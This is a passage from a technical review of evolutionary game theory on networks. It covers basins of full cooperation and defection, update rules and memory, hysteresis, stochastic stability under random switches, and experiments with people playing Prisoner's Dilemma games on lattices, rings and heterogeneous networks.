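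The basin explanation, which contrasts scale-free networks with small-world and random ones, also doesn't account for the results on regular networks. Regular networks have no hubs, yet their cooperation level at b = 1.9 was as close to zero as that of the scale-free networks. Rewiring about 300 of their 3,072 links, which turns them into small-world networks, raised it substantially. The absence of hubs therefore can't be the whole reason cooperation lasts on small-world networks. Rewired links might interrupt the kind of orderly spread that happens on the ring.

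Whether a population ends in full cooperation or full defection depends on both the network and the rule, and scale-free networks don't always lead to these extremes. *Temporal assortment of cooperators in the spatial prisoner's dilemma* (2020) used a different model and found nearly the opposite pattern. On a scale-free network, only 17 of 6,300 runs ended in full cooperation or full defection, and the median run ended with 89 percent cooperators. On a lattice and on a small-world network, the median was 100 percent, so at least half of the runs on each ended in full cooperation.

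The basin explanation is a reasonable reading of the scale-free results, and the star provides a mechanism for it, but the evidence is still indirect. Later work that measures basins directly mostly studies games played in groups. *Higher-order evolutionary dynamics with game transitions* (2025) maps the basin of full defection across the parameters of such a game, running 300 simulations per setting, each from a different random starting fraction. Applying the same design to the four networks at each value of b would show whether the explanation is correct.

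### Memory or update rule?

Zhang and colleagues changed both the update rule and the memory. They credit the rule with the reversal, because memory raises cooperation under all three rules they tried, but their results suggest that the reversal needs both changes. Cooperation was low at b = 1.9 when they used their rule without memory, and scale-free networks still had more cooperation when they used memory with proportional imitation.

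The same researchers examined the effect of memory under proportional imitation more closely in *Fence-sitters Protect Cooperation in Complex Networks* (Zhang, Aziz-Alaoui and colleagues, 2014). They simulated the weak Prisoner's Dilemma on random networks, again with 1,024 players and six links each on average. Fence-sitters are players who change strategy at least once. The table gives the cooperation level with and without memory.

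| Temptation | One round of memory | Ten rounds of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| 1.3 | 0.07 | 0.27 |

At a temptation of 1.1 or less, everyone ended up cooperating.

They explain the increase by comparing what each kind of player earns. If a fraction Q of the population cooperates, a player with six neighbours who always cooperates earns 6Q per round on average. One who always defects earns 6bQ, and one who cooperates half the time earns the average of the two. At b = 1.2 and Q = 0.21, with one round of memory, these payoffs are 1.26, 1.51 and 1.39. With ten rounds of memory and Q = 0.48, the totals over ten rounds are 28.8, 34.6 and 31.7.

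The gap between a permanent cooperator and a half-time cooperator grows from 0.13 to 2.9. The rule divides this gap by the larger degree times b but not by the number of rounds, so the permanent cooperator's chance of copying the half-time cooperator rises from about 2 percent to 40 percent by the end of the memory period. Under this rule, a longer memory has largely the same effect as stronger selection.

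This account does not explain how the cooperation level can rise. When permanent cooperators start to switch, they cooperate less, which by itself lowers the level. The level can rise only if permanent defectors also start to switch, but according to these averages they earn the most and have no reason to copy anyone. The increase must come from differences between neighbourhoods, which the averages leave out.

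Wang, Perc and colleagues (2012) separated the effect of averaging from that of memory in *Beyond pairwise strategy updating in the prisoner's dilemma game*. Their rule also compares the average payoffs of the two strategies in the neighbourhood, but it has no payoff memory and uses the random copying of the Fermi rule. The players were on a square lattice with four neighbours each and played a donation game. At a β of about 1.2, cooperators still made up 5 percent of the population when the cost of cooperating was 22 percent of the benefit. Under the ordinary Fermi rule, which compares two players, cooperators were down to 19 percent when the cost was only 2 percent of the benefit.

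They traced the difference to small clusters. Under the ordinary rule, clusters had to contain about 76 cooperators on average for cooperation to survive, but under the averaging rule fewer than seven were enough. A cooperator at the edge of a small cluster earns little, but the averaging rule compares the cooperators' average payoff with the defectors', and the cooperators' average includes a well-protected cooperator in the middle. For the smallest cluster that can persist, the cooperators in the comparison average 5/2 and the defectors 5/3 + 4r, where r is the ratio of cost to benefit. When copying is almost free of mistakes, the cluster therefore lasts if r is below 5/24, or about 0.21. Averaging also often let a few defectors survive at low r, where the ordinary rule would have removed them, so it widened the range of r in which cooperators and defectors coexist at both ends.

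Averaging can therefore produce long-lasting mixtures without memory, at least on a lattice. In preliminary tests, Wang and colleagues also found that their rule promoted cooperation on small-world networks, and on scale-free networks when each player's payoff was divided by its number of neighbours. The advantage on scale-free networks could disappear when players added up their payoffs, as they do in the model of Zhang and colleagues. This matches the pattern Zhang and colleagues reported and suggests that the averaging rule determines which networks favour cooperation, while memory determines how high the temptation can go before cooperation collapses.

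Studies with other kinds of memory don't reproduce the reversal, but each defines memory differently, so none is a replication. In *On the effect of memory on the Prisoner's Dilemma game* (2022), players consider their own or their neighbours' recent games. Short memories lowered cooperation and longer ones raised it, and cooperation was highest on scale-free networks whenever memory was present. *Memory-Based Snowdrift Game on Networks* reports high cooperation on scale-free networks when defectors held the hubs, which cooperators usually hold.

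### Changing the temptation during a run

All these simulations fix b for a whole run and restart from a random state for each new value. *Cooperation in changing environments* (Gracia-Lázaro, Floría and colleagues, 2013) instead changed b in small steps while the population kept playing, and let it settle after each step. The simulations used networks of 120,000 players, the weak Prisoner's Dilemma and proportional imitation. If a population has only one long-run state at each b, its cooperation level at that b should be the same whether b is rising or falling.

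On random networks, raising and lowering the temptation to defect, b, gave the same level of cooperation only if the change in b was reversed before the rarer strategy fell below about 0.2 percent of the players. Otherwise, cooperation persisted as b rose after almost everyone had cooperated, and defection persisted as b fell after almost everyone had defected. On random regular networks, the level was always the same in both directions.

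The clusters of permanent cooperators explain the difference. When b rises from a low value, one cluster spans nearly the whole random network and resists defectors up to about b = 1.16. It then breaks up, and at b = 1.23 there are about 160 clusters, the largest containing 15 percent of the players. By b = 1.8 only one very small cluster remains. When b falls again, that cluster doesn't grow noticeably until b drops to about 1.6. Below 1.23 the small clusters rejoin, but more slowly than they broke apart, so cooperation stays lower than it was when b was rising.

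About 5 percent of the 5,000 scale-free networks showed strong hysteresis, the name for this dependence on the past. The others looked reversible, but Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues suspected that their populations had not come close enough to full cooperation and full defection. When they changed the rule so that a few cooperators and a few defectors always remained, the populations could get closer to these extremes, and all 100 networks tested showed hysteresis. In the irreversible cases, b had to fall below 1, outside the Prisoner's Dilemma, before cooperation became almost complete again.

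For some values of b there are thus at least two long-lasting mixed states, each reached from its own set of starting states, and which one the population reaches depends on which extreme it was near before. Simulations that assign each player's initial strategy by coin toss never start near an extreme, so they can miss one of the two. Average cooperation plotted against b then looks like a single curve, although a population whose temptation changes slowly could follow either of two curves.

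### Three ways to lose cooperation

As temptation rises, the threshold between the two basins can move while both basins remain. The well-mixed Stag Hunt is the standard case, and the star with the averaging rule is a small network example. Scale-free networks under the Fermi rule behave similarly. Chen and colleagues found that the initial share of defectors barely affected cooperation on these networks when the temptation b was small, but a high share reduced it when b was large. They also measured the critical share of defectors above which cooperators die out. At every b, this share was highest when cooperators started on the hubs, so at the same temptation, cooperators can survive a large initial share of defectors with one placement and die out with another.

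A growing temptation to defect can also shrink the basin of full cooperation or full defection until it contains only that state. This happens to full cooperation on a long ring under proportional imitation when T exceeds 1 + S, and in the weak Prisoner's Dilemma with four neighbours, weak selection and death-birth updating when b exceeds about 1.36. It also happens to full cooperation on random networks under proportional imitation as b rises from 1.1 to 1.2.

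In group games, the cooperative basin may exist only under special conditions. *Explosive cooperation in social dilemmas on higher-order networks* (2023) studies a Prisoner's Dilemma that players play partly in pairs and partly in threes. A stable state with at least half the players cooperating appears abruptly once the share of three-player games passes a critical value, which depends on the payoffs. Full defection also remains stable, so the population still needs enough cooperators at the start to reach the cooperative state. However, *Simplicial closure fragments the explosive cooperation transitions in higher-order public goods games* (2026) reports that representing the groups differently replaces this kind of abrupt transition with many long-lived final states between low and high cooperation.

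Finally, a higher temptation can lower the cooperation level within a mixed state, while runs keep ending in that state until cooperators die out. This happens on random networks under proportional imitation, where the level without memory falls from 0.21 at b = 1.2 to 0.07 at b = 1.3. Poncela and colleagues found that, on random networks with an average of four links per player, fewer than 1 percent of players were permanent cooperators for b between 1.4 and 1.6, so nearly all the remaining cooperation came from players who kept switching strategies. The same happens on the lattice with the averaging rule and no memory, where the share of cooperators falls from about 52 percent when cooperating costs almost nothing to 5 percent near the point of extinction.

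A curve of average cooperation against b can look the same in all three cases, but the final states of single runs differ. When a threshold moves, runs at the same b split between high and low cooperation, and the split depends on the starting fraction and placement of cooperators. When a basin disappears, nearly all runs switch to a different final state over a narrow range of b. When cooperation falls within a mixed state, the runs stay close together as their level of cooperation drops. By this test, the scale-free networks of Zhang and colleagues seem to lose cooperation because the basin of full defection grows. On their small-world and random networks, runs didn't reach full cooperation or full defection, so temptation could only lower the level of cooperation in the mixture, and a long memory kept that level fairly high even at b = 1.9.

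## Does the starting basin still matter when players sometimes switch at random?

In nearly all the models so far, a population that reaches full cooperation or full defection stays there, because players only copy strategies that a neighbour is already using. But people experiment and make mistakes, and genes mutate. If players occasionally switch strategy at random, neither state is permanent. A lone defector eventually appears among the cooperators and sometimes takes over, and a lone cooperator can do the same among defectors. Over a long enough time, the share of time the population spends in each state depends on how hard that state is to leave, and the starting state stops mattering. In large populations, however, this can take longer than any simulation could run or any society could last.

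### The share of time in each state

Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, proved a formula for the case where random switches are rare. Let r_C be the probability that a single cooperator takes over a population of defectors, and r_D the probability that a single defector takes over a population of cooperators. Suppose that when all players are of one type, a random switch creates one player of the other type with the same small probability ε at each step. If ε is small enough, each attempted takeover succeeds or fails before the next switch, so the population spends almost all its time in full cooperation or full defection.

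At each step, a fully defecting population starts a successful move to full cooperation with probability ε × r_C, and a fully cooperating population starts a successful move back with probability ε × r_D. Over a long run, the population must make as many moves in one direction as in the other, so

(share of time in full defection) × ε × r_C = (share of time in full cooperation) × ε × r_D.

The two shares add up to 1, and ε cancels, which gives

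share of time in full cooperation = r_C / (r_C + r_D).

In a Stag Hunt with S = −0.5 and T = 0.5, played by ten players on a complete graph under the Fermi rule with β = 1, a lone cooperator takes over with probability 0.028 and a lone defector with probability 0.076. The population therefore spends 0.028 / (0.028 + 0.076), or 27 percent, of its time in full cooperation, whether it began with one cooperator or nine.

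Fudenberg and Imhof point out that the relative frequency of the two kinds of switch also matters. If defectors try cooperation three times as often as cooperators try defection, r_C counts three times as much and the share rises to 52 percent.

### Larger populations turn a small advantage into nearly all the time

Under the Fermi rule, r_C/r_D has a simple form. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, show that it depends only on the sum of the payoff differences between cooperators and defectors over all the mixed compositions of the population. With average payoffs, R = 1 and P = 0, that sum is N(1 + S − T)/2 − 1, so

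share of time in full cooperation = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [N(1 + S − T)/2 − 1])).

The term 1 + S − T is positive when full cooperation has the larger basin, meaning the well-mixed threshold is below one half. Economists then call cooperation risk-dominant, because it is the better choice for a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect. The table uses S = −0.5 and β = 1.

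| Players | T = 0.4 (threshold 0.45) | T = 0.5 (threshold 0.50) | T = 0.6 (threshold 0.56) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.002 |
| No random switches, large population, starting fraction drawn evenly | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

At T = 0.4, only slightly more than half of the starting states lead to full cooperation, but a population of 100 players spends 98 percent of its time there. In small populations, defection does better than the size of its basin would lead us to expect, because players do not play against themselves.

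These shares don't measure how long a population takes to leave one state for the other. With 100 players and T = 0.4, a lone cooperator takes over about once in 2.8 million attempts, and a lone defector about once in 154 million. With 1,000 players, full defection survives more than 10^51 random switches on average, even though the formula predicts full cooperation nearly all the time. A simulation of such a population that starts below the threshold will therefore stay near full defection for as long as anyone runs it, so the basins still predict what happens in any observable period.

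The extreme with the larger basin also doesn't prevail under every update rule. *Evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations with strong selection and weak mutation* (Fudenberg, Nowak and colleagues, 2006) studies the Moran process, in which a player reproduces with probability proportional to its payoff and the offspring replaces a random player. As the population grows, the share of time spent at one extreme again approaches 1, but that extreme can be the one with the smaller basin. One example amounts to a Stag Hunt with R = 24, S = 1, T = 8 and P = 16, where the threshold is 15/31, or 0.48. Full cooperation has the larger basin and the higher payoff, yet large populations spend almost all their time in full defection.

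This happens because the Moran process depends on the ratio of payoffs, while the Fermi rule depends on their difference. A lone cooperator earns 1 while defectors earn about 16, so it reproduces about one-sixteenth as often as each defector. A lone defector earns 8 while cooperators earn about 24, so it reproduces about one-third as often as each cooperator. Adding the same amount to every payoff would leave the basins and the Fermi results unchanged but could change which state the Moran process favours.

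### The one-third law

Comparing r_C with r_D shows whether the population spends more time in full cooperation or full defection. Biologists often ask instead whether r_C is greater than 1/N, its value by chance alone. Traulsen and Hauert show that, for large well-mixed populations and weak selection, r_C is greater than 1/N if the threshold is below one third. The same limit applies to the network threshold under death-birth updating.

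When copying is nearly random, a population that starts with one cooperator has few cooperators more often than it has many. Averaged over the time until one strategy takes over, the fraction of cooperators is one third. Selection therefore helps the invasion if cooperators would earn more than defectors when one third of each player's partners cooperate. The same argument applies to a lone defector, so there are four cases, depending on whether selection helps each invasion.

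| Threshold fraction of cooperators | Lone cooperator | Lone defector | State with more of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/3 | better than chance | worse than chance | full cooperation |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | worse than chance | worse than chance | full cooperation |
| 1/2 to 2/3 | worse than chance | worse than chance | full defection |
| above 2/3 | worse than chance | better than chance | full defection |

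The one-third law stops working when selection is strong relative to population size. With 100 players, S = −0.2 and T = 0.5, the threshold is 0.29. At selection strength β = 0.01, a lone cooperator takes over with probability 0.0101, slightly above the 0.01 expected by chance. At β = 1, the probability is only 0.0016, because the first few cooperators lose too quickly. The population still spends 53 percent of the time in full cooperation at β = 0.01 and more than 99.99 percent at β = 1, since strong selection hurts a lone defector much more than a lone cooperator.

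The law holds for many models of reproduction and copying. *Universality of weak selection* (2010) credits Lessard and Ladret with proving it for a very large class of processes from population genetics. But *Role of the effective payoff function in evolutionary game dynamics* (2018) identifies imitation processes for which the law is reversed.

### When one switch is never enough

Fudenberg and Imhof's formula applies only if a single random switch can lead the population out of at least one of the two states, full cooperation and full defection. In a large well-mixed Stag Hunt where players always move towards the better strategy, neither a lone cooperator nor a lone defector can spread. The population can then leave either state only if enough players switch at nearly the same time to carry it over the threshold between the two basins.

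*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) models a finite population in which the currently more successful strategy always expands, except that any player may switch at random in any period. With 100 players, S = −0.5 and T = 0.4, cooperators earn more than defectors when there are at least 47 of them. Leaving full defection therefore takes 47 simultaneous switches, and leaving full cooperation takes 54. If each player switches with probability ε, these events have probabilities roughly proportional to ε^47 and ε^54. As ε shrinks, leaving full cooperation becomes far less likely than leaving full defection, and the population spends almost all its time in full cooperation. In large populations, the risk-dominant state is always the one that takes more switches to leave.

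H. Peyton Young reached the same conclusion in 1993 from different assumptions. In his model, players choose the best reply to a sample of recent plays and occasionally make a mistake. A state is stochastically stable if the population still spends a positive share of its time there as mistakes become extremely rare. According to *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008), Young's model selects the risk-dominant state in two-strategy games with two strict equilibria.

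Both results depend on how likely mistakes are in each state. Fudenberg and Imhof cite a proof by Bergin and Lipman that the selected state can change if mistakes become infinitely rarer in one state than in the other. In the example with 100 players, suppose that players in full defection switch by mistake with probability ε² instead of ε. The 47 switches needed to leave full defection then have a probability proportional to ε^94, far smaller than the ε^54 for leaving full cooperation, so full defection is selected.

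### Why a ring can change quickly

With ε = 0.0001, the probability of 47 simultaneous switches in any one round is about 10^−159, so they will practically never happen. In 1993, Glenn Ellison showed that the wait is much shorter if players interact only with their neighbours. Fudenberg and Imhof analyse his model on a ring with an odd number of players, each linked to the two nearest. All players update at once, and each chooses the best reply to its neighbours' current strategies.

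A player with one cooperating and one defecting neighbour earns 1 + S by cooperating and T by defecting, so it cooperates if T − S < 1, which is the condition for cooperation to be risk-dominant. Suppose this holds and one player in a fully defecting ring switches to cooperation. In the next round, both its neighbours cooperate, while the player itself, still facing two defectors, goes back to defecting. In the round after that, the first player faces two cooperators and cooperates again, as do the players two steps away on either side. This alternating pattern spreads around the ring, and if the number of players is odd, the gaps fill in after the two sides meet. A ring of 101 players reaches full cooperation in 100 rounds.

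In a cooperating ring, a lone defector returns to cooperation in the next round, and its neighbours keep cooperating because each still has one cooperating neighbour. One random switch can therefore lead from full defection to full cooperation but not back, so r_D is 0 and the formula gives full cooperation all the time. With ε = 0.0001, the first random switch to cooperation in a defecting ring of 101 players comes after about 100 rounds on average.

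This speed depends on players working out their best reply. If they imitate instead, a lone cooperator on the ring earns 2S, less than any defector, so nobody copies it. Cooperation could spread only from two adjacent cooperators, so a neighbor of the first cooperator would also have to switch at random before the first went back to defecting.

### Radius, coradius and intermediate steps

Ellison (2000) turned this kind of argument into a general method. The radius of a state is the smallest number of random switches that can take the population out of its basin. The coradius is the number needed to reach that basin from the worst starting point. If a state's radius is greater than its coradius, the population spends almost all its time there when the probability ε of a random switch is small, and the expected time to reach it is at most of the order of ε^(−coradius). In the well-mixed example,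 full cooperation has a radius of 54 and a coradius of 47. On the ring, its coradius is 1 and its radius is more than 1.

The coradius can greatly overstate the wait to reach a basin if the network can settle in other stable states along the way. Suppose a network has three groups of 11 players, with so few links between them that each group settles by itself. Five cooperators are enough to convert a defecting group, and seven defectors are enough to convert a cooperating one. Moving from full defection to full cooperation takes 15 switches, five in each group, so the coradius of full cooperation is 15. This is well above its radius of 7, so the basic test is inconclusive.

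But the 15 switches need not happen together. Once one group has converted, the population can stay in that state until five more switches happen in another group. Ellison's modified coradius subtracts the radius of each intermediate resting state, which gives 15 − 5 − 5 = 5. This is below 7, so full cooperation prevails in the long run, after a wait of the order of ε^(−5) instead of ε^(−15).

Many networks have resting states, in which no player gains by switching. Xia, McAvoy and Su (2025), in *Behavioral alignment in social networks*, counted these states in coordination games, which include the Stag Hunt, with players who choose best replies one at a time. On networks of 30 players with four neighbours on average, small changes in structure could change the number of resting states by orders of magnitude. More clustering and more unequal degrees both reduced it. When a coin toss decided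 each player's first strategy, the most common final state was one in which everyone used the strategy with the lower threshold. Players took longer to settle on clustered networks and less time on networks with hubs. The model has no random switches, so the study doesn't show how long players take to leave a resting state.

One of their networks shows how far random switches could move long-run behaviour from the well-mixed prediction. It is a row of hubs, each linked to the next and to a few players who have no other links. With ten hubs, three such players linked to each hub and a fourth linked to each end hub, every hub has five neighbours. For any threshold between 0.4 and 0.6, a hub cooperates when at least three of its neighbours do and defects otherwise, and the other players follow their hub. This network has 2^10 = 1,024 resting states.

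The rule treats both strategies the same way, since three of five is a majority for either. If random switches are equally likely in both directions, the long-run cooperation level is therefore exactly one half at both T = 0.4 and T = 0.6. In the well-mixed population of 100 under the Fermi rule, it was 0.98 at T = 0.4 and 0.002 at T = 0.6. A larger basin in the well-mixed game gives full cooperation no advantage on this network. A single switch by a hub can also move the population from one resting state to another, if the hub's neighbors revise before it does.

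### Random switches on networks with hubs

Even the basin size on the network itself can be a poor predictor of the level of cooperation when players sometimes switch at random. On the ten-player star under imitate-the-best, 49 percent of starting states lead to full cooperation in the weak Prisoner's Dilemma with b between 1 and 2. But a lone cooperator always dies out, so r_C is 0, while a lone defector takes over if it is the hub, so r_D is 1/10. The formula therefore predicts that the population spends no time in full cooperation. The results differ because basin size counts all starting states equally, while r_C and r_D depend only on the states one switch away from full defection or full cooperation.

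Hubs on larger networks have the same weakness, because a hub that switches to defection among cooperators earns a high payoff and its neighbours soon copy it.

Ichinose, Satotani and Sayama (2017), in *How mutation alters the evolutionary dynamics of cooperation on networks*, simulated random switching in a strict Prisoner's Dilemma with S = 1 − T and the Fermi rule. About 1,000 players had four neighbours on average. After each revision, the player's strategy flipped with probability m. The table gives the fraction of cooperators after a million single revisions, averaged over 500 runs.

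| Network | Starting fraction of cooperators | m = 0 | m = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random regular, T = 1.005, β = 10 | 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Lattice, T = 1.005, β = 10 | 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Scale-free, T = 1.25, β = 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.19 | about 0.48 |
| Scale-free, T = 1.25, β = 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.97 | about 0.48 |

Without random switches, the scale-free networks had two basins. Of the 500 runs that started with 20 percent cooperators, 407 ended in full defection and 93 in full cooperation. With random switching (mutation) at m = 0.01, the starting fraction of cooperators made no difference. Ichinose and colleagues conclude that mutation replaced the two stable extremes with a single mixture, and that scale-free networks are the most vulnerable to mutation. They attribute this vulnerability to the loss of cooperating hubs.

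They also conclude that mutation always harms cooperation, but their simulations don't quite support this. On the scale-free networks, random switches more than doubled cooperation in runs that started with 20 percent cooperators. The switches removed the dependence on the starting level, which helped some runs and harmed others.

It is also uncertain whether the runs settled at a mixture. Ichinose and colleagues infer the mixture from the average gradient of selection, which put it at 14 percent cooperators, far below the 48 percent in the simulations. They attribute such errors to the gradient ignoring which players occupy the hubs. Since the 48 percent is an average over 500 runs, it could also come from runs that spend part of their time near full cooperation and part near full defection. Plots of single runs would show which happened, but Ichinose and colleagues include them only for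 m = 0.

Random switches at this rate are too frequent to count as rare in Fudenberg and Imhof's formula. With 1,000 players and m = 0.01, about ten players switch at random in the time it takes everyone to revise once, so new switches arrive long before the effects of earlier ones have died out. At m = 0.001 and below, the gradient still showed two stable states on the scale-free networks.

### Jumps after unpredictable waits

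Between these two regimes, a population can stay near one state for a long time and then move abruptly to the other. *Higher-order evolutionary dynamics with game transitions*, the 2025 study of games played in pairs and threes, contains examples. Its 5,000 players use the Fermi rule, and about one player per generation switches at random when the population is at an extreme. If a pair or group has at least two cooperators, it plays a richer game in the next round; otherwise it plays a poorer one. This gives cooperators an advantage once there are enough of them.

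When all games have three players, the paper's well-mixed equation has a threshold at about 8 percent cooperators. Populations that start below it end in full defection, and those that start above it settle at a stable mixture with about 92 percent cooperators. In simulations with the same payoffs, some runs stayed near one of these two states throughout, and others jumped between them after unpredictable waits. The low threshold probably makes it easier to leave full defection, since only about 390 cooperators have to arise by chance for the population to escape that basin.

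These jumps affect how to read the measured basins. The researchers averaged cooperation over time steps 15,000 to 20,000 and left out runs that were not stable in that window. Their results therefore show where runs are after a moderate time. The long-run share of time in each state could be quite different, and measuring it would require runs long enough to contain many jumps.

Cooperation can also collapse suddenly without random switches. *A homoclinic route to asymptotic full cooperation in adaptive networks*, for example, models a Snowdrift game in which players with the more successful strategy tend to keep their links. When links changed much more often than strategies, populations of 100,000 players spent long periods near full cooperation, interrupted by sudden episodes in which most players defected.

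The cycle begins when cooperators happen to earn slightly more than defectors. The cooperators keep more of their links and become linked mainly to one another, so they earn still more and attract imitators. When almost everyone cooperates, the few remaining defectors have little influence, and the population changes very slowly. But whenever a cooperator copies one of them, the new defector keeps its links to many cooperators. The defectors' payoffs then rise rapidly, and defection spreads until the population is mixed again.

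In this model, a population still stays at full cooperation once every player cooperates, and small populations do reach that state. In populations of more than about 100 players, chance fluctuations usually set off the next collapse before the last defector disappears. The collapses come at irregular intervals, which are longer in larger populations.

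## Do basins predict how people behave?

The basins described so far come from simulations in which players follow a fixed rule, usually copying neighbours who earn more. Whether people have the same basins depends on whether they follow such a rule. Several research groups have tested this by paying volunteers to play on artificial networks.

### A Prisoner's Dilemma with 1,229 students

In December 2011, 1,229 students in their last year at 42 schools in Aragón, Spain, played a weak Prisoner's Dilemma online at the same time. Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, 2012) placed 625 of them on a 25-by-25 lattice with four neighbours each. The other 604 played on a network where the number of neighbours varied widely, from 2 to 16. Two cooperators earned 7 points each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator,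 and every other payoff was zero, so b was 10/7, or about 1.43. In each round, students chose one action to play against all their neighbours, then saw what each neighbour had done and earned.

There were theoretical reasons to expect cooperation to do well here. For b = 1.43, four neighbours and death-birth updating, Ohtsuki and Nowak's equation gives a mixture with 83 percent cooperators. In simulations by Chen, Fu and Wang, scale-free networks had reached full cooperation at b = 1.4. Among the students, cooperation fell quickly from about 60 percent to about 40 percent, then slowly to about 30 percent over 51 rounds. The curves for the two networks were nearly identical.

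The same students then played 59 rounds in which the software gave them new neighbours each round, and cooperation was low from the start. This second phase is weak evidence about the value of fixed neighbours, because the students had already spent 51 rounds learning to defect. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between the two networks.

### Did the students copy better-earning neighbours?

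Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues checked whether a student's next choice depended on the largest gap in earnings per game between cooperators and defectors nearby. It did not. It depended on the student's own last choice and on how many neighbours had cooperated, a pattern that Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, had seen on a smaller lattice and that the field calls moody conditional cooperation. If ρ is the fraction of neighbours who cooperated in the last round, the fitted probabilities of cooperating on the large lattice were

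- 0.457 + 0.122ρ for a student who had just cooperated,
- 0.350 − 0.149ρ for a student who had just defected.

A cooperator surrounded by cooperators defected 42 percent of the time, and a defector surrounded by defectors cooperated 35 percent of the time. Under pure imitation, both figures would be zero. Neither full cooperation nor full defection could last among these students, so neither had a basin in the sense used for imitation rules.

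The fit also predicts how cooperation in such a population would change over time. If 60 percent cooperate and every neighbourhood matches the average, cooperators repeat their choice with probability 0.53 and defectors switch with probability 0.26, which gives 42 percent cooperators in the next round. Repeating the calculation gives 38 percent, and cooperation then settles at 37 percent. A population that starts at full cooperation or full defection reaches the same level within about four rounds. The fit for the unequal network gives a steady level of 39 percent. There is no threshold fraction, and every starting level leads to a single mixed state.

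This calculation reproduces the quick early drop but not the slow decline afterwards, which Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues attribute to conditional cooperators turning into defectors over time. It also treats all students alike, although a few cooperated in more than 70 percent of rounds and many in fewer than 20 percent. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) had used a model with such a mix of people, and predicted the same level of cooperation on very different networks as in a well-mixed population.

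The experiment's software rescaled earnings to hide how many links each neighbour had. If a neighbour with two links had earned 10 points, a student with five links saw 25. A hub therefore did not look richer than a poorly connected player who earned the same per game. In simulations, averaging payoffs in this way can remove the advantage of hubs. The experiment therefore tests whether unequal networks help people cooperate when they see earnings per game, but not what would happen if hubs visibly earned more.

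Later evidence suggests that people do respond to what others earn. In *Do people imitate when making decisions?* (Grujić and Lenaerts, 2020), 144 people, mostly students in Brussels, played in groups of 16 on a four-by-four lattice. Eighty saw their neighbours' choices and earnings, and the other 64 saw only the choices. In the fitted model, the chance of switching strategy was about 29 percent when there was no gap in earnings. With a gap of 10 points, it was about 44 percent for those who saw earnings and 35 percent for those who didn't.

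Payoffs had some influence, in the direction that imitation rules assume. But players switched 29 percent of the time even when there was no payoff gap, and under proportional imitation they would never switch in that case. Grujić and Lenaerts add that seeing a richer neighbour may provoke an emotional reaction rather than deliberate copying. Cooperation fell from 50 percent to about 30 percent in both groups.

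### An experiment in which fixed neighbours helped

Rand, Nowak and colleagues, in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, suspected that earlier experiments failed because their games did not favour cooperation on a network. In theory, a network favours cooperation in a donation game only if the benefit-cost ratio b/c is greater than the number of neighbours k. They list six earlier experiments that did not meet this condition, including a lattice with b/c = 3 and k = 4.

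Rand and colleagues therefore varied both b/c and k. Players sat on a ring, linked to one, two or three players on each side, and could pay 10 points per neighbour to give each neighbour 20, 40 or 60. Three of the nine combinations have b/c above k: a ratio of 4 or 6 with two neighbours, and a ratio of 6 with four. For these three, they also ran versions that reshuffled players' positions every round. The 1,163 participants, recruited online, played 15 rounds in 48 sessions of about 24 players. Players saw their neighbours' choices and total payoffs.

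The regressions in their supplement give these cooperation levels for a session of average size:

| Condition | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed neighbours, b/c above k | 65% | 53% |
| Fixed neighbours, b/c equal to or below k | 61% | 36% |
| Reshuffled neighbours, b/c above k | 61% | 42% |

With fixed neighbours and b/c above k, cooperation stopped falling in the second half of the game, but it kept falling in the other two conditions. Cooperators formed clusters only in the first condition, where the share of cooperators was about 14 percentage points higher among a cooperator's neighbours than among a defector's. A smaller laboratory experiment, in which 109 Yale students played 50 rounds with two neighbours each and b/c = 6, gave a similar result. Cooperation was stable on the fixed ring and declined when positions were reshuffled.

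The three favourable combinations also have higher ratios on average, which could raise cooperation by itself. When Rand and colleagues controlled for the ratio, the difference in the last round remained, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.047, up from 0.002 without this control).

The result agrees with the theory about when cooperation survives, but not about how much cooperation there is at the end. In Ohtsuki and Nowak's equation, the basin size of full cooperation jumps from 0 to 1 when b/c rises above k. In the experiment, about half the players were cooperating at the end. One reason is that people sometimes try the other strategy even when all their neighbours are playing the same one as they are. Where b/c was above k, cooperators with only cooperating neighbours defected 5 percent of the time, and defectors with only defecting neighbours cooperated 17 percent of the time.

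The condition b > kc might also matter for people who don't imitate. When it holds, a cooperator with a single cooperating neighbour earns more than zero, which is what everyone would earn if all defected. Rand and colleagues suggest that some people may keep cooperating as long as they are no worse off than they would be if everyone defected.

### Why did the experiments disagree?

The weak Prisoner's Dilemma has no single benefit and cost, but Rand and colleagues use a general measure that equals b/c in a donation game:

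(R + T − P − S) / (T + P − R − S).

The Spanish students' payoffs give a ratio of 17/3, or about 5.67, which is well above the average number of neighbours on either network. Grujić and Lenaerts chose payoffs of 5, 6, 1 and 0, which give a ratio of 5 for players with four neighbours, and expected 45 to 60 percent cooperation. Both experiments met the condition, but cooperation fell to about 30 percent.

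Population size may explain the result on the small lattice. The rule b/c > k is exact only for very large networks. Taylor, Day and Wild showed in 2007 that for N players in equivalent positions, under the same weak selection and death-birth updating, b/c must exceed (N − 2)/(N/k − 2).

| Experiment | Players per network | Neighbours | Ratio in the experiment | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
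| Grujić and Lenaerts | 16 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Rand and colleagues, two neighbours | about 24 | 2 | 4 or 6 | 2.2 |
| Rand and colleagues, four neighbours | about 24 | 4 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice | 625 | 4 | 5.67 | about 4 |

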